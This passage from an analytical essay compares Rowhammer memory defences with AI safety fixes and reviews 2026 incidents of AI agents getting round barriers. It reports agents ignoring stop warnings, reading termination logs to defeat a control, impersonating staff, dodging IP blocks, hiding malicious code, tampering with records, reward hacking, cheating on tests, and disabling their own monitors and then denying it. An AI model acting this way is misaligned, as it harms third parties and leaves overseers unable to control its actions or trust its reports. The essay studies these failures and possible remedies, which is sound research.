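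Bounds have drawbacks too. Taneja and Qureshi put the slowdown from PRAC at about 8.4% even when nobody is attacking. *Understanding the Security Benefits and Overheads of Emerging Industry Solutions* (2024) found that attackers could use PRAC's pauses to slow a computer down, and *When Mitigations Backfire* (2025) studies how the timing of those pauses can leak information. These are real weaknesses, but they don't let attackers flip bits again, which was most of what made Rowhammer dangerous.

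### When the searcher comes with the product

The owner of a vulnerable memory chip can reduce the risk by controlling which programs run on the computer. The owner of an AI system has no such option if the system itself searches for ways around its restrictions. Any difficult task may start such a search, even if the user and the developers are honest. A clean record on easy tasks would then be much like a memory chip's clean record under ordinary programs.

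AI developers have an advantage over the makers of DDR4 chips because they can change a model after releasing it, but a quick repair may not last. Adding a penalty for each bad behaviour that appears is an empirical defence, and several generations of such defences in memory chips made attacks harder without stopping them.

The memory cases also show that some defences can survive an attacker's search. A bound on activations would hold against an AI attacker as well as a human one, as long as the attacker couldn't alter the counters or find another mechanism. The bound is possible because every Rowhammer attack has to activate rows repeatedly, and the chip can count activations. Engineers can measure roughly how many are safe, and the chip can interrupt before there are too many.

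PRAC has no obvious equivalent for AI in general, because nobody knows of a number of actions, words or training steps below which a misaligned system is harmless. A developer can count an agent's commands, but one command may delete a database while thousands of others only read files.

Bounds are more promising for particular kinds of harm. Keeping a backup out of a coding agent's reach is a bound because it doesn't rely on guessing what the agent will try next. It holds only if the access control works and nobody with access deletes the backup for the agent. Like the row counters, the access control is outside the process that might be searching, whereas a penalty in training is part of the search.

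## Whether AI systems adapt when a behaviour is blocked

To find out whether an AI system adapts, we would want results from the same system before and after a countermeasure, like those from the DDR4 modules. Much of the evidence from 2026 covers only one of the two. A model that cheats on a test has found an unintended route, but it might have taken that route whether or not anyone had blocked another.

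It also matters whether the behaviour came from training search, run-time search or an opponent, because evidence of one source is not evidence of the others.

### Routes that developers had not noticed

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model from the Chinese company Xiaomi, describes a common form of reward hacking in the training of coding agents. The agent receives a bug report and a copy of some software, and earns a reward if its fix passes a set of tests. Often someone has already published a fix for the same bug, and an agent that finds and copies it gets the same reward as one that works out the fix from the bug report. Training then strengthens the habit of looking for published fixes, and the score rises even though the model hasn't become better at fixing software.

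Xiaomi's developers cleaned up the training tasks, audited the training as it ran and added examples in which the model's reasoning acknowledges and corrects a mistake. They also had another agent look for ways to earn the reward without doing the work. It found many that the developers had not seen during training and that their earlier clean-up didn't cover. The developers continued until the agent could no longer find a successful exploit in any task.

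As with DDR4 memory, a deliberate search found problems that ordinary running had not. This is weaker evidence that training adapts, because it shows that other routes were open after the first clean-up but not that training would have found them. The final clean result also depends on how capable the searching agent was, so a more capable model might still find a route that this agent missed.

### Agents that meet a barrier

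The best evidence of run-time search comes from an experiment by the security company Irregular, described in Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data* (2026). Each agent had to find an internal web application, and a file on the system offered a shortcut. If the agent tried to read the file, it got a notice with a request to refrain. Irregular ran four models 30 times each, and the agents got the restricted information anyway in 107 of the 120 runs (89%). GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 did so every time, after about six warnings per run on average. Kimi K3.1 did so in 25 runs and GLM-5.3 in 22.

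Here the same agent met a barrier and then tried something else, often several times. But nobody had told the agents in advance that the file was off limits, and Irregular deliberately chose a setting where little restrained them except the environment's own controls. The notice was also only a request, which an agent built to complete a task may treat as one more obstacle, much as it would treat an error message.

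Irregular then tried a stricter control that ended a run as soon as the restricted information appeared, so the agent in that run could learn nothing from its failure. But agents in later runs could read a log of the actions that had led to earlier terminations, which was enough for every model to eventually get past the control. The log gave them some of the feedback that helps a searcher get past two barriers, so the search continued from one run to the next. Developers who use this kind of control would therefore benefit from keeping its records where agents can't read them.

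A less tidy case in October 2026 had a longer series of barriers. Trajectory Labs, a research company, wanted to see how agents would respond to an impossible task. It asked them for the official answers to nonexistent problems in FrontierMath and repeatedly told them never to give up. FrontierMath is a set of hard mathematics problems run by the research organisation Epoch AI. According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, about 40 agents began probing Epoch's real website on 20 October. In three hours they sent 487 messages, some in the names of Epoch employees, and 36,411 requests to a decoy Epoch had set up.

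The researchers moved the test to a copy of the site. On 23 October some agents worked out that it was a copy and returned to the real one. The researchers blocked the addresses the agents had used, but an agent found another. They then added a barrier against direct connections, but an agent still obtained public pages from the site. This looks very much like what Yudkowsky expects when a system looks for the nearest unblocked strategy. The agents searched at run time with fixed parameters, so training on penalties played no part.

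Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* says that the agents accessed no private data, so the site's more important protections held even though the countermeasures failed to keep the agents away. Trajectory Labs identified the model as Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch did not verify this. Nobody had told the agents to attack a website or impersonate anyone. But they had an impossible task and orders never to stop, which strongly encourages a model to look for other routes, so their behaviour is weak evidence of how the same model acts when it can do what the user asks.

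### Cheating as a problem for measurement

Search can also spoil the tests meant to measure a system. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates a model's "time horizon", which is how long a person would need for a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day.

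When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic agent program. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task disallows. The estimate depended heavily on how METR scored those attempts:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon |
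|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours |
| Leave those attempts out | 71 hours |
| Count it as success | More than 270 hours |

Suppose, for example, that a model solves three of ten long tasks honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if we exclude the tasks it cheated on, since it solved three of the remaining six. The time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, so how we count cheating on long tasks can change it a great deal.

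Leaving the attempts out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the 71-hour estimate ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Even under the usual rule, the interval ran from 5 to 40 hours, and METR did not consider any of the three estimates robust. Based on other test scores and the general trend, METR thought the model's abilities were not far beyond those of its competitors.

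Still, the test did reveal the cheating, and METR described it and changed its conclusions accordingly. The result also doesn't show a model adapting to a fix, since METR didn't block one way of cheating and then check whether the model used another. METR adds that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing seven models on simulated computer networks. The agents had internet access so that they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers normally use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* says that agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of the 122 runs.

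| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered carrying on under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

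The agent responded to that challenge by changing what the person who had objected could see, which is the part of the incident most relevant to adaptation. This goes beyond trying another command after an error, because the agent was trying to influence what another person would think. However, the target was an outsider who was in the way of its task, and there is no sign that the agent was working against AISI. AISI found that none of the agents tried to break out of the isolated test environment or attack AISI's own systems.

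AISI thinks the agents were basically trying to complete the task. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the challenge within the intended limits. That doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had everything they needed. Nobody had explicitly told the agents to leave real people alone, and AISI can't yet tell to what extent they thought the situation was fictional.

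The table's figures for misbehaviour, about 21% of runs for Mythos 5 and 3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, are not reliable estimates of failure rates because the runs were not independent. One agent left public instructions and accounts for others, and later agents found and used them, so most of the actions belonged to a single connected effort. By the 3/*n* rule, even 44 independent clean runs would be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 7%, and these 44 were spread over five models.

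### A check that did not exist

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a more detailed record, up to 13 July, of the attack on Hugging Face that led Narayanan and Kapoor to revise their view. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified weakness. According to the test's creators, about 30 to 40% of the tasks are impossible to solve that way. The agents were supposed to be isolated, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 took part in the attack.

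Within hours of starting the board, the agents had a way to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They could have passed by submitting these answers. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym, and in their reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained each answer. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented such a check. The agents put enormous effort into finding a way past the check they expected, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

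So hundreds of agents changed what they did because of a defence that existed only in their reasoning. It had some of the effect of a real defence, since it discouraged them from submitting the answers they had. But it also gave them a reason to attack a company unrelated to their tasks. Developers who add a check may need to ask both whether it works and what a system will do to get past it.

METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its records showed a clear interest in altering the record of their own actions, or nearer 50% by looser criteria. About 7% of the records contained alterations, all apparently small experiments. The agents didn't find a general way to fool the automated scorer during the period METR studied. In every case METR saw, the stated reason for tampering was to fool the scorer, not people. The agents showed little interest in disguising their chain of thought,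 the text a model writes while working out what to do, although a scorer with the full record could have read it.

Other AI agents did most of the reading behind these findings, because the records were too long for three investigators to get through in their six days at OpenAI. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR found that they often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about, and it couldn't rule out that they had misled it. The incident is also a poor guide to the products that people can buy, because about 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI calls highly persistent and did not intend to release.

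### When the obstacle is an overseer

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently trying to fool a scorer, not the people responsible for them. In two incidents at OpenAI in October 2026, agents came closer to opposing the people responsible for them. NDTV's *OpenAI Says 2 Of Its AI Agents Disabled Their Own Safety Monitors* reports that an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system on 3 October. Someone had told it not to send messages on the company's chat application, and it treated this as permission to switch off alerts to OpenAI's security team. Three days later, a GPT-6 Astra agent removed its own monitor while copying code from another project, then told the programmer that it had not.

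OpenAI also found several cases of agents starting software with monitoring switched off. It is still investigating whether the models followed instructions overzealously or tend to evade monitoring, and says, "We don't yet have a satisfying explanation for this behavior." Collins (2026), in *OpenAI agents turned off their own guardrails*, calls the second agent's denial a lie.

The first incident may have been an innocent mistake. The alerts were messages, and the agent had orders not to send messages, so it may have applied a badly worded rule too widely. The second is harder to explain that way, because copying code does not obviously involve removing a monitor. The false report adds to the suspicion, though an agent can also misreport its work because it has lost track of what it did. We would want to know whether the agent removes monitors more often than other code of similar size and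 purpose, but two incidents are too few to tell.

In its June evaluation, METR had already noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. OpenAI had told METR of incidents, including some in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence. METR was still somewhat reassured because the behaviour was fairly easy to see. It reasoned that if OpenAI could detect this, OpenAI would probably also detect more serious behaviour, such as systematic power-seeking.

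METR warns that a fault becoming rarer in later models might not be good news, because the models may have learned to avoid detection. Penalizing the visible signs of misbehaviour can lead a model to conceal the misbehaviour instead of stopping it. METR therefore approves of OpenAI's practice of not training against the chain of thought, which puts less pressure on the model to hide its intentions there.

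If a system recognises a test, its behaviour there may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in use. METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment. But recognising a test need not make a system behave better. When agents in the Trajectory Labs experiment worked out that they were on a copy of Epoch's website, they went looking for the real one. This was almost the opposite of what Volkswagen's cars did, which was to cut their emissions when they detected a laboratory test. The agents had recognised that the copy didn't hold what they were after, and they don't seem to have been trying to make a good impression.

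That is only one experiment, and the worrying case is harder to observe. A system that behaved well because it had recognised a test would look the same on the record as one that behaved well for good reasons. Testers can look for signs of recognition in the chain of thought, but these are useful only while the system has no reason to leave them out.

### How often it happens elsewhere

None of these experiments measures how often AI systems misbehave in ordinary use. Trajectory Labs set an impossible task, Irregular gave its agents few safeguards and AISI turned the filters off. They were testing what the systems could do under pressure, much as a materials laboratory bends a sample until it breaks. The 89% in Irregular's experiment applies to agents that had run into that barrier in that setting, and most requests to an AI system never lead it to a barrier of that kind.

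Some evidence comes from outside the laboratories, but it doesn't give a rate either. For *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (2026), Cable, Chiu and colleagues searched the records of two public web services for traces of AI agents. They found aggressive attempts to get public data from many American government sites, including those of the White House and several states. They also found two crude hacking attempts, one against the US Department of Education and one against Canada's national library and archives. Both failed, and the researchers found no case of an agent obtaining information that wasn't already public.

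Transluce, the research organisation that published that study, lists similar findings in *Incident Investigations*. One entry reports that models from the MiniMax, GLM and Grok families tried to get past website restrictions while working on public benchmarks, though none is known to have succeeded. These reports show that such attempts are not confined to models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and that ordinary restrictions may often be enough to stop them. But the records include only agents that left a trace. Nobody knows how many others met a restriction and stopped, so we can't calculate how often agents that meet a restriction try to get past it.

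### Fixes that carried over to new tests

There is also good evidence that developers can reduce known failures in ways that last beyond the original test. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents the job of finding better training methods. They chose ten failures, among them deception, reward hacking, flattering a user by agreeing with false beliefs, and seeking power for no good reason. The procedure for each failure was roughly this:

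1. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research and proposed training methods.
2. A monitor checked that each method didn't use the test data or copy answers from a stronger model.
3. The agents trained a small model for about 30 minutes and sent it to a separate program for scoring.
4. They saw the scores on three to five tests of the failure and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

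The score measured how much of the possible improvement a method achieved. If the original model scores *b* on a test and the trained model scores *s*, and the best possible score is 1, the improvement is

(*s* − *b*) / (1 − *b*).

For example, a model that goes from 60% to 70% honest answers has closed a quarter of the gap to 100%. The researchers combined the test results using the geometric mean, which is low if any one result is low. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 5% on another has an ordinary average of 42.5% but a geometric mean of 20%, since √(0.80 × 0.05) = 0.20. An agent could therefore gain little by improving on one test and neglecting the rest.

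The researchers hid a further test for each failure from the agents. The leading method did better than the original model on all ten hidden tests. The methods the researchers selected for further study also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and they reduced the failures in nearly all of a separate series of simulated conversations designed to provoke them. But when the agents worked with only one test, the improvement did not carry over. This fits Armstrong's suggestion that a system might learn the rule behind several patches if the examples differ enough.

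The reduction was only partial, however. The full set of agents closed about 23% of the gap in one comparison run on flattery and 29% in another. Engineers who had fixed a quarter of a known defect might see progress, but they would not claim that the fix would last.

The agents doing the research also cheated at times. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, and excluded them. In most of these cases, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to score higher by chance. Other agents imitated the format of the tests in their training data, or disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. Only one of the 39 reached the top three in its group, and it was a lucky repeat of a method that already worked. The rules and monitors apparently worked here, but the agents weren't trying very hard to evade them.

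Chen and colleagues made an early attempt to test whether such methods will also work on the next, more capable generation. They had Claude Sonnet 5 train an early version of the slightly stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full training.

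That is encouraging, but the 65% comes from the same kind of simulated conversation that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. Choosing the best of 50 by a score makes the score look somewhat better than the model is, as with the 1,000 versions of a model in the earlier example. The two models were also close in ability. The researchers say they did not test whether any of the improvements survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. That test would show most directly whether a fix lasts, because the search for higher reward during further training could undo it.

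Another approach, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), adjusts the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, without changing its parameters. One way to find a "hacking direction" is to subtract the model's average activations when it is working honestly from its average activations when it is hacking a reward. If *v* is that direction and *h* is the current activations, the product *h* · *v* measures how far the model has moved towards hacking. The researchers adjust the activations only when this product exceeds a threshold, so that honest work is mostly unaffected.

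They developed the method on coding tasks and found that it also worked on reward hacking in ordinary language, without making the model less capable. A fix at run time may have an advantage over a penalty, because training hasn't selected for ways around it. This would no longer be true if developers kept training the model with the adjustment on, since a version that hacked rewards without moving along *v* would keep its reward.

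All of this work depends on failures that people can already measure, because the automated researchers have nothing to improve without a test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) adds that much of alignment research consists of vaguer questions whose answers supervisors can't easily judge. Automated research on those questions could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice, leaving developers confident in a fix that doesn't work. This could happen even if none of the systems is trying to sabotage the research.

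### Task, habit or opposition

The agents in these incidents may only have been pursuing the tasks that people had given them. AISI understands its own case this way, and this reading fits most of the others. The Hugging Face attack grew out of attempts to pass a test, and the agents on Epoch's website were trying to get the answers that Trajectory Labs had asked for. If this reading is right, giving agents tasks they can complete and clear limits should make a large difference, but it may not be enough. ExploitGym's instructions said that only the intended weakness would count, and the agents went to great lengths to get round that rule.

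A second reading is that training has taught the models to behave this way whatever the task. OpenAI has said that its agents were using unsanctioned message boards during training as early as May 2026, two months before the attack. One researcher told METR that agents had in some cases been trained to collaborate with one another, which could explain why so many joined in. A habit learned in training would also explain why some of AISI's agents went beyond their task when they had no need to. But agents in the Trajectory Labs experiment, which apparently ran on another company's model, also set up a message board. So the cause must be something common to both companies' training or something about the situation, rather than a quirk of one training run at OpenAI.

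The third reading, that some of these systems oppose oversight as such, has the least support. The agents at AISI left their test environment alone, and those at Hugging Face tried to deceive a scoring program but left their reasoning visible to anyone who looked. The best evidence for this reading is the removed monitor and the false denial at OpenAI, and OpenAI hasn't decided what they mean. The question isn't settled, because a system that opposed oversight competently would leave less evidence than these did.

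The remedy depends on which reading is right. If a system is merely pursuing its task, it needs better tasks and barriers that don't depend on its cooperation. If it has learned a habit, its training needs to change. Opposition would make the results of any later test harder to trust. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to find out whether this kind of misbehaviour stems from particular training runs, and whether a developer's planned countermeasures would address the cause. METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months. Testers could also run an experiment in which they give a model a task it can easily complete, forbid it to touch its monitor, and ensure that disabling the monitor would not help with the task. If the model disabled the monitor anyway, pursuit of the task would be a poor explanation.
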